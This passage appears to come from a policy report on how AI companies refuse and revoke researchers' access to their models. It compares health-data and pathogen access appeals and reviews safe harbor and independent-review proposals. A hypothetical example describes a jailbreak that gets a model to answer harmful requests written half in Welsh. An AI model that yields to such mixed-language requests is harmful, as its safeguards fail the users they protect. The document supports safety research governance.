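ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot on the Commission's list, so the designation did not cover Anthropic's Claude. Chatbots inside other designated services, such as Grok on X, may be covered through those services.

The law also gives researchers access to data, not permission to use a model. The delegated act's examples include users' engagement histories, the results of tests on new features, and records of how a company moderates content, but not model weights. The list is open-ended, so a researcher could ask for weights, but OpenAI would almost certainly object that they were trade secrets and that sharing them would endanger its security. The regulator could address part of that objection by requiring a secure system. The researcher would still have to show that studying a systemic risk required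 the weights, when logs or test results might be enough.

From January, Varga could ask the Irish regulator for OpenAI's records of how often ChatGPT search refuses dangerous requests in Hungarian compared with English. She would need to translate her employment contract first, and she would have trouble justifying the Welsh part of her project because the research has to concern risks in the EU. She could not use Article 40 to get research credits, a place in a vetted access program, permission to send harmful requests or a review of her ban.

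## Health data and dangerous pathogens: access rules with written appeals

Two US access systems have been running for years, unlike the EU's procedure for non-public data. The All of Us Research Program, funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), lets researchers study health data from volunteers. The Federal Select Agent Program decides who may work with "select agents", the germs and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants, such as anthrax and ricin. Although misuse of the health data or the select agents could do serious harm, both programs let people who lose access appeal in writing. Those people generally remain without access until the appeal ends.

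### What triggers enforcement at All of Us

Researchers analyze All of Us data on the program's own platform and may not take individual records away. They have to sign its rules again at least once a year. The current version, the All of Us Research Program's *Code of Conduct* (2026), forbids them, among other things, to:

- try to identify volunteers or their relatives;
- copy individual records off the platform, even in a screenshot;
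- publish figures about fewer than 20 people without permission;
- share a login, even with another approved user;
- connect an AI tool that could export individual records;
- use the data for marketing, or for research that stigmatizes a group.

A Resource Access Board decides whether a project follows the code. Its members are experts in research ethics, privacy and security, along with representatives of the volunteers. The board audits projects periodically and investigates complaints from users or the public. Software also raises an alert when it detects a possible security breach, usually because someone tried to download data. An error message or an oversized file can also trigger the alert, so the software presumably flags some honest researchers.

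All of Us can close a researcher's account, put the researcher's name and employer on a public list of violators, report the matter to the NIH, and seek financial or legal penalties. The code doesn't specify which penalties apply to which breaches. It also lets the program revoke anyone's access "for any reason", which is as broad as the sole discretion clauses in AI companies' contracts. But the program has also committed to a detailed appeals procedure, and a company with the same discretion could do so too.

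### Two appeals within the program

Under the All of Us Research Program's *Data User Appeals Policy*, a researcher may appeal each of the board's decisions twice. The first appeal is due within 30 days after the program sends notice of the decision, though a researcher with a good excuse may ask for more time. It must contain the case's record number, the reasons for the appeal and any other supporting information. The program assigns a review team with suitable expertise, which may include its own staff and leaders.

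A researcher who loses has another 30 days to appeal to the program's chief executive, this time explaining why the first appeal was wrongly decided. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

At both stages, the program must update the researcher within 14 days and at least every 14 days after that, but it has no deadline for deciding. The policy covers the board's decisions, so it may not help an applicant whom the program never let in, or a user whose access the program's leaders revoked without involving the board.

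Sanctions stay in force while a user appeals. This is sensible, because otherwise a data thief could keep access for several more weeks by filing even a hopeless appeal. But this reasoning only justifies sanctions that prevent further harm. Once the program has closed an account, publishing the user's name does little more to protect the volunteers, and the program can't undo the damage if the user wins. The policy doesn't treat naming differently from closing an account, so the program could publish the name on the first day. It would be fairer to keep the account closed but wait until the appeals finish before naming anyone.

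### A researcher accused of sharing a login

Paul Hendricks, a hypothetical epidemiologist, studies kidney disease with All of Us data. On March 2 he is in Chicago all day, but ten minutes after he first connects, his university's VPN (software that reroutes internet traffic) sends his second connection through Atlanta. The program sees his account active in both cities and suspects that he gave his password to a student.

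The code lets the program lock his account at once. The board contacts the project's owner if it needs more information to investigate a complaint, so it may ask Hendricks to explain. But unlike an EU vetted researcher, he has no guaranteed chance to respond before he loses access. Suppose the board doesn't ask, and on March 16 it notifies him that it found him guilty of sharing a login and that his account will stay closed. He has until April 15 to appeal.

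An appeal that said only "I did not share my login" would be valid but unconvincing. Hendricks needs to explain why his login was used in two cities, but the appeals policy doesn't require the board to show him the login records. If the notice mentions Atlanta, he can send the VPN log and probably win. If it doesn't, he may waste his first appeal proving that his student was in class that day.

Suppose he appeals on March 23, receives his first update by April 6, and loses on May 4. The rejection mentions Atlanta, so he gets the VPN log from his university and appeals to the chief executive on May 18, before the June 3 deadline. The chief executive reinstates him on July 13. He has lost 17 weeks, even though everyone met every deadline in the policy.

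He can probably pick up the analysis where he left off. Users choose a version of the dataset when they set up a project, so his earlier results should still match the data.

If Hendricks had shared his login with a colleague who also had approval, he would have broken the rule without exposing any records to an outsider. He would do better to admit this and ask for a lighter penalty, since an appeal can change the penalty as well as the finding.

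### Who may work with dangerous pathogens

A laboratory needs a registration certificate to hold select agents, and each person with access to them needs a separate approval. Both last at most three years. The FBI checks each person's name against government records, including criminal and immigration databases.

The rules for individuals are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*. The government must refuse or revoke access if someone is a "restricted person", a legal category that includes fugitives, unlawful drug users, foreigners in the country unlawfully, and people convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. The government may also refuse, limit or revoke access if a federal agency reasonably suspects the person of terrorism, knowing involvement with a violent organization or working for a foreign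 power, or if doing so is necessary to protect public health and safety.

A laboratory can lose its registration on similar grounds, or for not meeting the safety and security requirements, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005). Officials also have milder options. An older guide, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, describes closer monitoring, a voluntary plan to correct problems, and a partial suspension that may cover only one scientist, one room or one germ. Officials suspend the whole laboratory when danger is imminent, and revoke its registration if it is unwilling or unable to comply. A suspended laboratory must stop its experiments but may keep its samples in secure storage.

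The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review* (2012) gives a laboratory 30 days to appeal against the denial, suspension or revocation of its registration, and an individual 180 days to appeal against a decision on personal access. Either appeal must be made in writing to the Secretary of Health and Human Services and state its factual basis. The Secretary's decision is final within the government, but the losing side can then go to court.

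A refusal or revocation of registration stays in force until the final decision. The health regulations don't mention suspensions at this point, but the Agriculture Department's parallel rule on plant diseases keeps those in force too, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration* (2025). The health regulations don't address individuals either, but nobody may handle select agents without a current approval, so a scientist who appeals presumably can't work with them until the decision.

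The appeals clause sets no deadline for the Secretary and doesn't require a written explanation. The same regulations do require the Secretary to give written reasons when a laboratory asks again for permission to treat a weakened strain as harmless, so the right to reasons is clearer in a dispute about a microbe than in one about a scientist's own record. When a laboratory itself ends a scientist's access, it must tell the government why, but the regulations don't require it to tell the scientist. The scientist can't use the federal appeal either, because it covers only the government's decisions.

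### Evidence that the scientist cannot see

The law behind the program, the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, requires the government to promptly notify anyone it refuses. But on appeal, the Secretary may rely on evidence the person never sees if disclosing it could compromise national security or a law enforcement investigation.

If the person sues, the government can ask the judge to read such evidence in private. If the judge decides that the person needs some of it to respond, the government can delete the sensitive details or replace them with a summary that the person can answer. The government can also appeal immediately against an order to disclose more.

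Suppose an informant told the FBI that a microbiologist had met a member of a violent group. A summary of the evidence could name the member without mentioning the informant, and the microbiologist might reply that he was her brother-in-law and they had met at a wedding. Without the summary, she could only deny the link in general terms. But the law provides for summaries only in court, so she might go through her whole appeal to the Secretary without one. An AI company that rejects a security researcher on confidential evidence could do better by offering a summary at the first appeal.

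### The case of Joseph Poett

Joseph Poett, a chemist at the Department of Agriculture, spent three years contesting the government's badly explained refusal to give him access to select agents, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Poett v. United States of America* (2009). In 1992 he had written to the British ambassador that he regretted taking part in Noraid, an Irish American group that the US government linked to terrorism or violence. When he applied for access in 2006, the government refused, calling him a "restricted person" because of his involvement with such an organization.

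Officials had mixed up the two legal categories. They used wording from the rule on people whom an agency reasonably suspects, and left out the requirement that the involvement be "knowing". Poett guessed correctly that the problem was Noraid, and he pointed out both mistakes in his appeal. Eight months later the FBI upheld the refusal, writing that he had not shown an error about his "conviction status", although the dispute was not about a conviction. When he asked the program to reconsider, it corrected the category but left it unclear whether the FBI suspected him of knowing involvement.

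In September 2009 the court sent the case back for a better explanation because it couldn't tell what the FBI had concluded. It did not order the government to give Poett access or decide whether officials had violated his right to due process. Poett had kept his job in the meantime, after a week of paid leave.

The internal appeals failed even though Poett had identified the mistakes at the start. This may be partly because, under the rules at the time, the program sent appeals like his back to the FBI, which had made the mistakes. The current clause omits that step and gives individuals 180 days to appeal instead of 30. The Secretary may still consult the FBI in practice.

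### Refusals and appeals in numbers

All of Us does not appear to publish how many users it has sanctioned, how many appealed or how many won, so outsiders can't tell whether appeals ever succeed.

The Federal Select Agent Program publishes much more. Its annual report for 2024, which came out in September 2025, gives these figures:

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| People with current approval at the end of the year | 8,902 |
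| Approvals granted or renewed | 4,210 |
| People refused as restricted persons | 18 |
| Appeals by restricted persons | 4 |
| Successful appeals | 0 |
| Laboratories registered at the end of the year | 230 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

The program also reports why it refused the 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had criminal convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one had been the subject of an official finding about mental health.

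Four appeals are too few to show much. Even if each appeal had a 30% chance of success, all four would fail about 24% of the time. The list of reasons is better evidence, because officials can check most of them, such as a conviction, against public records. But the 18 refusals include only restricted persons, so the count may omit refusals based on suspicion, which is how the government finally classified Poett's.

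Delay can also keep the number of refusals low, because a laboratory that withdraws while waiting does not count as refused. In 2024 the program approved one laboratory that had applied in 2019, while another 2019 applicant withdrew.

### What AI companies could adopt

The simplest parts of the All of Us procedure would take an AI company very little work. Software could give each case a number, send the researcher instructions on what to submit and by when, and post an update every two weeks. This would have helped the people on OpenAI's forum who couldn't tell whether anyone had read their applications. A second appeal to a more senior person takes more work, but it let Hendricks use what he had learned from losing the first.

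Partial suspension would be useful too. The company that cut off Ines Varga could have blocked her harmful requests and left the rest of her account working, so she could still analyze the answers she had already collected. It could also have locked her stored work without removing it, as the pathogen program does with a suspended laboratory's samples. Midjourney, by contrast, deleted Reid Southen's image history when it banned him.

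The pathogen program's statistics are probably the best thing to copy. Its law keeps secret details such as where a laboratory is and which germs it holds, but not overall numbers of refusals. If the government can publish why it denied people access to anthrax, an AI company can't easily argue that similar totals would endanger security. A very small program might have to combine several years of figures so that readers couldn't identify applicants.

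### Where the comparison breaks down

The pathogen program handled four appeals from restricted persons in 2024. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If 1% of those went to Anthropic's chief executive, he would decide about 30 every working day. The All of Us procedure is therefore realistic only for a smaller group, such as people with research credits or vetted access.

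AI companies also have harder judgments to make, because they usually have to infer a user's purpose from what the user typed, while an FBI clerk can look up a conviction. They will probably make more mistakes, so the low number of appeals in the pathogen program is a poor guide to how many they should expect. Keeping a sanction in force may also achieve less, because a person banned from one chatbot can often use a competitor's, while a scientist who loses access to anthrax can't legally get it from another laboratory.

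Commercial conflicts of interest are a bigger problem. Both government systems use internal review, and Poett's case shows that officials can be reluctant to admit a mistake even when they have no commercial interest. Two internal appeals would offer less protection at an AI company, whose reviewers may be judging one of its critics. Some All of Us rules would also be risky for a company to copy. The program can end a project that has "significant potential to stigmatize" a group, and a company with the same power could stop a study of racist answers from its own model by arguing that publishing them would spread the insults. Poett could at least ask a federal court to demand an explanation, while a user of an AI model may have only a contract to rely on.

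Finally, health records and frozen samples remain usable after a long appeal, but AI models change quickly. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026 and had reached GPT-6.2 Sol by early December. A researcher locked out for 17 weeks, as Hendricks was, could easily return to a different model. A company that keeps sanctions in force during an appeal should therefore either decide within days or let researchers who win finish their work on the version they were using.

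## Proposals for independent review of AI companies' decisions

A researcher banned by OpenAI or Anthropic usually has to go to arbitration or court to have anyone outside the company review the decision. Since 2022, several groups have proposed giving outsiders a role much earlier, either when a company chooses who gets access or when a researcher contests a ban. The parts of these proposals that companies and governments have adopted mostly concern lawsuits.

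### Protection from lawsuits and protection from bans

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbor) and not to ban them (a technical safe harbor). Good-faith researchers are people who test a system to find or fix its flaws and take care to avoid harm.

In the US, a company could sue a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under a copyright law that forbids bypassing digital locks. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would treat the research as authorized and waive any terms that forbid it. The safe harbor could not protect anyone from criminal charges, such as those a researcher might face for testing whether an image model will make illegal pictures.

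Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith researchers and would reinstate any it had penalized by mistake. It could not restrict research for being against its interests. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

No company is known to have sued Reid Southen, Tim Boucher or the researcher with the Samsung television, but all three lost their accounts. The technical promise not to suspend researchers' accounts would therefore have helped them more than the legal promise not to sue. The technical promise is harder to make because the company has to distinguish researchers from attackers while the account is still active.

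### How the technical safe harbor would work

Longpre and colleagues sketched a procedure for this:

1. The researcher registers the project in advance, giving the API key, the institution and proof of affiliation, the investigators, the timeline and any topics that would break the usage policy.
2. When the company flags an account, it looks for a matching registration. If there is none, it may suspend the account.
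3. If there is one, the company applies three tests. Does the account belong to a recognized research institution? Do the violations fit the registered topics and dates? Is there any evidence that the researcher broke the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw without telling the company first?
4. An account that passes can be exempt from enforcement. If the company still has concerns, it may suspend the account and then contact the institution or the supervisor with its reasons.
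5. The researcher may appeal, ideally to an impartial, independent reviewer who applies published criteria within a fair time, such as 30 days. The company may also ask the head of the department whether the institution stands by the work.

Suppose Ines Varga gets her account back and plans a second study. She has noticed that the model sometimes answers a harmful request if half of it is in Welsh, and she wants to measure how often this jailbreak works. On March 1 she registers 3,000 requests about fraud and burglary that she plans to send from April through June.

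On April 14 a filter flags the researcher. She was first banned because the enforcement staff never saw her application, but this time software immediately finds her key in the register. Her university is on the list, the requests match her plan, and she has reported her early results without publishing them, so she passes all three tests and continues working.

Now suppose 60 of the requests ask for malware, because the test set she translated included some. She fails the second test, and the company suspends her on April 15. She appeals on April 20, explaining that all 60 asked for software to steal bank passwords, which she had counted as fraud. The reviewer agrees with her on May 20, the last day allowed, but by then she has lost five of the study's 13 weeks.

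She could write that appeal only if she knew that the 60 requests were the problem. In the sketch, the company gives reasons only when a researcher has passed the tests, and it gives them to the institution or supervisor. A researcher who has failed a test needs the reasons even more, and should get them directly.

### Who would fall outside the protection

A researcher without an institution fails the first test, no matter how careful their work is. The procedure would probably not have protected Southen, although he co-wrote the proposal. The affiliation test also conflicts with an argument the paper cites approvingly elsewhere, that a safe harbor should depend on how people behave rather than who they are.

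The affiliation test exists because a company can phone a university to check on an applicant, so an impostor would have to fool the university too. Longpre and colleagues suggest relaxing it by including nonprofit groups such as EleutherAI and Masakhane on the list. Such a group could read an independent researcher's plan and then vouch for the researcher. A company could also accept a public record of responsibly reported flaws in place of an affiliation, which might have covered the researcher with the television.

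The second test works badly for exploratory research. People who look for jailbreaks often don't know two months ahead what they will be trying, so they would need a way to amend a registration within a day or so. Otherwise they will register every topic they can think of, and the form will no longer help the company tell registrants apart.

Registration also warns the company about the study. If Varga writes that she will mix Welsh and English, the company could block that one trick before April without fixing similar ones. Her results would then make the model look safer than it is. She could avoid this by leaving the full plan with her university and giving the company only her key, her dates and the broad topics. The reviewer could open the full plan if there was a dispute.

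### Letting universities or a public body approve researchers

Longpre and colleagues also suggested that companies let trusted universities and nonprofits decide who gets access. Each would receive its own API keys, approve its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as a trusted intermediary for research on Meta's user data. The paper recommended that the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing power and data with researchers, help select the organizations so that companies couldn't choose only friendly ones.

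Having universities vet applicants would mainly help with refusals. Applicants would no longer need the approval of the company they want to study, and a university can check its own staff list much more easily than OpenAI can. But universities can be slow and cautious, as the 18-day wait that Lavinda described suggests, and they would become more cautious if they were held responsible for misuse.

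If a university has 200 approved researchers, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of causing a serious incident through misuse, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 87%. If the company cancelled the whole university's keys after one incident, most large universities would lose access within a year or two, and hundreds of people who did nothing wrong would be cut off. A company should suspend the individual's key first, and act against the university only if it keeps approving people carelessly.

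### Stanford's review board

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a Foundation Models Review Board, drawn from universities, companies and civil society. The company would still make the final decision, but would find it harder to decide unfairly in private.

A developer would announce which models were available for research. Researchers would submit a proposal of two or three pages, stating what access they needed and how they would manage the risks. At least three members of a review board, one of them from the developer, would judge the proposal's scientific merit, its importance and its plan for avoiding harm. They could question the applicant before making a recommendation. This might have helped the Dutch team whose DSA application failed partly because of the language of its documents. The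 developer would then approve, reject or defer the proposal. It could ignore the board's recommendation, but the wider community would know if it did.

The developer would both take part in the review and make the decision, so the decision would not be independent. The board's power would come from publicity. That power could be considerable if a company had to explain why it had rejected a study that outside experts recommended, but a company that didn't mind criticism could keep rejecting such studies.

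Applicants would also link any similar proposals they had sent to other developers, so that reviewers could coordinate. This would save work, but one company's mistaken rejection could lead others to reject the applicant too.

The proposal covers refusals of access and has no procedure for revocations or appeals. Two years later, Longpre and colleagues still described the board as a proposal, and nobody appears to have set it up. Using it to review applications for ordinary research credits would be too expensive. With 3,000 applications a month, three reviewers per application and half an hour per review, the board would need about 28 people working full-time. It makes more sense for the few researchers who want something a company doesn't sell, such as a model that doesn't refuse requests.

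### Committing to conditions in advance

Kembery and Reed propose that companies write "Responsible Access Policies" before any dispute arises. Each company would draw up a table matching groups of users, such as governments, trusted auditors, the research community and the public, with kinds of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. For each combination, the company would test the risks and benefits and state whether the evidence supported giving access. It would also state who was accountable for the decision and what would cause it to change.

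The policy would cover both refusing and revoking access, but only for whole groups. It would have been most useful in June 2026, when Anthropic secretly weakened Fable for people developing large language models. It would have required Anthropic to publish in advance what evidence justified limiting that group. Kembery and Reed also recognize that withdrawing access can hurt people who depend on it, and suggest that companies look for ways to reduce the burden.

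These proposals don't include a way for an individual researcher to appeal. Varga could show that her group was entitled to API access and still have no one to hear her complaint that the company had misread her 60 requests. But a reviewer needs a rule to apply, and a good access policy would provide one. If a company had promised to revoke researchers' access only for listed reasons, the reviewer could check whether one of them applied. If the policy instead let the company revoke access at its "sole discretion", the reviewer would have much less to check.

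### What companies have adopted

OpenAI was the first company to act. In January 2024, after reading a draft of the safe harbor paper, it extended its legal safe harbor to cover some research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. In March 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks that are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). But accepting a report does not by itself protect researchers from being banned if they had to break the usage policy to write it.

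Anthropic runs a bug bounty that excludes jailbreaks and harmful outputs, and asks people to email those to a separate address. Under its policy, Anthropic generally presumes good faith in anyone who follows the rules, but reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide otherwise. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was to remove that kind of discretion.

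In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue, to exempt the research from some of their terms, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers research on the company's own systems that is reported while the program is active. A study that finds no flaw to report might therefore not qualify.

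The exemption from terms should help against some bans, since a company can't fairly punish a breach of a rule it has waived. It would not help if the company can close an account without alleging a breach. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account bans or appeals.

HackerOne advises its customers not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and says they may not withdraw protection retroactively. If a customer and a researcher disagree, they should look to best practices, but nobody has the job of deciding what those require. A bug bounty platform could be a convenient mediator because it deals with both sides, but the company is its paying customer. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a client, and Anthropic's policy reserves the discretion that HackerOne advises against.

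Companies also have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default. Once a company opts in, though, only HackerOne's staff can turn the AI safe harbor off, which makes it harder for the company to drop the promise during a dispute.

### What governments have adopted

The strongest promise against retaliation is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Companies that follow its safety chapter must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similarly safe or safer than one already assessed. They must also publish criteria for judging applications, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

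The companies promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided that the evaluators:

- do not deliberately disrupt the service;
- do not deliberately misuse confidential user data;
- do not deliberately endanger public safety;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

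That procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless the case is exceptional. By comparison, the custom in security research lets companies keep a flaw quiet for about 90 days.

"Technical retaliation" presumably includes closing an account, so the code covers revocation as well as lawsuits. It protects refused applicants much less, because they can read the criteria but the measure gives them no right to reasons or an appeal. The measure also doesn't designate anyone to decide whether an evaluator broke a condition. If a company says that a test endangered the public, the evaluator could complain to the European Commission. The Commission gained power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A complaint might lead to an investigation, but it wouldn't guarantee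 that the evaluator got the account back.

The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta or Midjourney. The promise also seems to protect only evaluators whom a company has chosen, so it would not protect an artist with an ordinary subscription.

A separate part of the code requires outside evaluation of a model's systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a company is exempt if the model is already proven comparably safe or if the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company that had turned away every qualified applicant should not be able to use the second exemption, but regulators could catch such a company only if they knew about the refusals.

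It is also unclear who counts as qualified. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications it should require of outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). A clear standard would let refused evaluators show that they met it, but it could also exclude small groups if it required years of experience or expensive certificates.

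The AI Act gives researchers no right of access like the one in the Digital Services Act. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked the EU to amend the AI Act so that researchers and civil society could access data and models, at least for high-risk systems.

US measures go less far. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring anti-hacking charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop, but that policy covers only prosecutions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. Congress does not appear to have passed such a protection in 2025 or 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects AI company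 employees who report dangers, but it gives outside researchers no appeal against a refusal or a ban.

| Measure | Refusal | Revocation | Lawsuits and charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's extended safe harbor (2024) | Not covered | Unclear | Covers claims by OpenAI |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor (2026) | Not covered | Partly, by waiving some terms | Covers claims by the company |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Published criteria, but no appeal | Forbids retaliation against chosen evaluators | Forbids retaliation against chosen evaluators |
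| US Justice Department policy (2022) | Not covered | Not covered | Covers criminal anti-hacking charges |

None of these measures gives a researcher a hearing before an independent reviewer.

### What a company should publish each year

Companies could publish better figures without giving up any control over access. They would need to count each research program separately. The first table below is an invented example for a vetted access program.

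| Applications | Count |
|---|---|
| Received | 2,000 |
| Approved in full | 700 |
| Approved in part | 100 |
| Refused: outside the program's priorities | 250 |
| Refused: scored below the cutoff | 220 |
| Refused: not eligible | 200 |
| Refused: affiliation not confirmed | 150 |
| Refused: incomplete | 150 |
| Refused: possible conflict with the usage policy | 60 |
| Refused: reason withheld for security | 20 |
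| Withdrawn | 50 |
| Undecided at the end of the year | 100 |

The row for withheld reasons would show whether the company was using security as an excuse. Withholding reasons for 20 of 1,050 refusals would seem reasonable, but withholding them for 900 would not.

The company should also publish the median wait, counting undecided applications. Suppose it decides 45 of 100 applications within ten days and leaves the other 55 waiting for more than three months. The median for decided applications alone would be ten days at most, even though most applicants are still waiting.

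The second table covers appeals in the same program. In this example, the company revoked 40 researchers' access during the year, and its staff heard each appeal before an outside reviewer could.

| Appeals | Against refusal | Against revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 120 | 24 |
| Reversed by company staff | 30 | 4 |
| Taken to the outside reviewer | 20 | 8 |
| Reversed by the outside reviewer | 3 | 4 |
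| Median time to a final answer | 16 days | 19 days |

Separate success rates for the two kinds of reviewer show a pattern that a single combined rate would hide. The outside reviewer agreed with the company on 17 of 20 refusals but reversed half of the revocations that company staff had upheld. Eight cases are too few to prove anything, but if the pattern continued for several years, it would suggest that the staff were poor at judging their colleagues' bans.

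Companies would have to define their terms, because OpenAI's EU files count warnings as suspensions. They should also follow each year's decisions until the appeals are over, even if this delays publication by a few months. Otherwise, some of the reversals reported for one year will be of bans from the year before. Companies should also publish the figures in one place. Tech Policy Press lists centralization as the first of six principles for reports of this kind.

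### When the numbers are small

In a small program, a table of reasons for revocation can reveal why one person lost access. Suppose that of the 40 revocations, 20 were for requests outside the registered plan, 12 for sharing an account, six for false information on the application, and two for publishing a flaw too early. If colleagues know that a researcher who lost access never shared an account or published a flaw, they can narrow the accusation to requests outside the plan or false information on the application.

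A common precaution is to hide any count below five. The company would have to merge the two revocations for early publication with the six for false information and report eight revocations on "other grounds". If it hid only the two, a reader could work out the number by subtracting the other 38 from the total of 40.

Large counts can also reveal information about individuals. If the company reported that all six researchers who lost access in one country had supplied false information, anyone known to be among the six would be publicly identified as having done so. The company should therefore not break down the grounds for revocation by country or university in a program of this size.

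Merging categories hides the figure that outsiders most need to see, the number of revocations for publishing too early. Retaliation would be likely to show up there, and a company could conceal these revocations for years under "other grounds". The company could instead publish a total for that ground every three years, once there were enough cases, and give the exact annual figures to the outside reviewer in confidence. Researchers could still make their own cases public.

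### Who should choose and pay the reviewers

A reviewer whom the company picks and pays has a reason to keep it happy. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish auditors under contract to a developer from those with no contract, and warn that contractors may cater to their clients' interests. The same applies to a reviewer of bans who hopes to get more cases from the company next year. Even an honest reviewer could favor the company by giving it the benefit of the doubt in close cases, and most appeals that reach this stage will be close.

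If researchers can't pay for independent review, AI companies could fund it without being able to drop a reviewer who kept reversing their bans. Judges take a salary from the government and still rule against it, and the government can't easily dismiss them for doing so. To give reviewers similar protection, several companies could pay a fixed yearly amount into a common fund, whatever the reviewers decided. A university association or another outside body would appoint each reviewer for a single term of perhaps four years, and software would assign cases at random.

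Independent reviewers could still be biased. Academic reviewers may sympathize with academics, or may compete with the appellant for the same grants, so they would have to declare their interests and step aside where necessary. Government reviewers would be independent of the company but not of the government, which would matter if the company were in dispute with the government, as Anthropic was in June 2026. A mixed panel seems safer than relying on any one group.

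### The cost of reviewing appeals

The workload for independent reviewers would be modest if they served only registered researchers, though they could not hear appeals from every banned user. Suppose 5,000 researchers register, and checking each form takes 15 minutes. If the company suspends 150 of them in a year, half of those appeal, and each appeal takes five hours, the total is 1,625 hours, or roughly one person's full-time work for a year.

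Registrations would probably increase once people learned that registering protected them from bans. With 50,000 registrations, the company would need ten people, and many of the forms would come from people with only a vague idea of doing research. It would then make sense for universities to check their own staff, as in the delegated system.

### False researchers

A more serious worry is that a criminal could register a fake study and use the model freely until the company found out. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on how users behave, which investigators can judge afterwards, so a malicious user would gain nothing in the end.

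This reply works well for the legal safe harbor, because a company that finds out later that the research was a sham can still sue. It works less well for the technical one, because a ban is meant to stop harm now, and a later finding of bad faith can't undo a cyberattack. The paper acknowledges that its proposals need more engagement with counterarguments and more evidence about these trade-offs.

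The better reply is that the procedure still lets the company suspend anyone at any time. An impostor would also have to get past a recognized institution and stick to the registered topics. These safeguards should be enough for most topics, including Varga's topics of fraud and burglary. For biological weapons, the company should suspend first, even when the registration is in order, and then decide the appeal within a few days instead of 30.

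As with vetted access, the company could withhold sensitive reasons from a suspected impostor and show them only to the reviewer.

### Trade secrets

A company might object that outside reviewers would learn how its filters work and what its unreleased models can do. NTIA accepted that outside access can put trade secrets at risk. But in a dispute like Varga's, the reviewer needs only the registration, the flagged requests and the company's reason, most of which came from Varga. If a case depended on how a filter worked, the reviewer could read the details on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. NTIA mentions a suggestion to copy the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which embeds teams in major banks, though the suggestion concerned evaluating models.

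Secrecy is a better reason for refusing researchers who want to look inside a model, but technology is making it less convincing. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets a researcher get answers about a system without seeing the system itself. In one trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer. The enclave hid the model from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, and it produced proof that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours.

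The trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that anyone can download, and a public set of questions, so neither side risked exposing a real secret. Beers and Toner expected that handling the largest models would take significant engineering work. They also note that the system's owner has so far kept the right to reject any question. A company could use that right to block an embarrassing study without citing trade secrets. Beers and Toner therefore suggest legislation as a backstop. One possible template is a proposed US law under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to supply the data.

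### The right to choose partners

Companies could also argue that nobody should force them to work with people they don't trust, and that a refused applicant loses nothing they already had. Sharing an unreleased model takes staff time and goodwill, and a company might share less with everyone if it expected a reviewer to overrule its choices.

This argument is persuasive for free credits and close collaborations, and Stanford's proposal is consistent with it because the developer makes the final decision. A reviewer could also respect it by checking only whether the company had followed its own published criteria. For example, if Anthropic announced that it would fund only research on deception, the reviewer could not make it fund Varga's work on Welsh, but could object if it rejected a study of deception for being off topic.

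The argument that a company needs to choose its partners is much weaker once it has granted access. A researcher who has hired an assistant and run half of the experiment has relied on the company's decision, and the company can wait for the project to end before choosing someone else. The argument is weakest for ordinary paid accounts. The company sells those to millions of people without choosing any of them, so it can hardly use this argument to justify revoking a critic's access.
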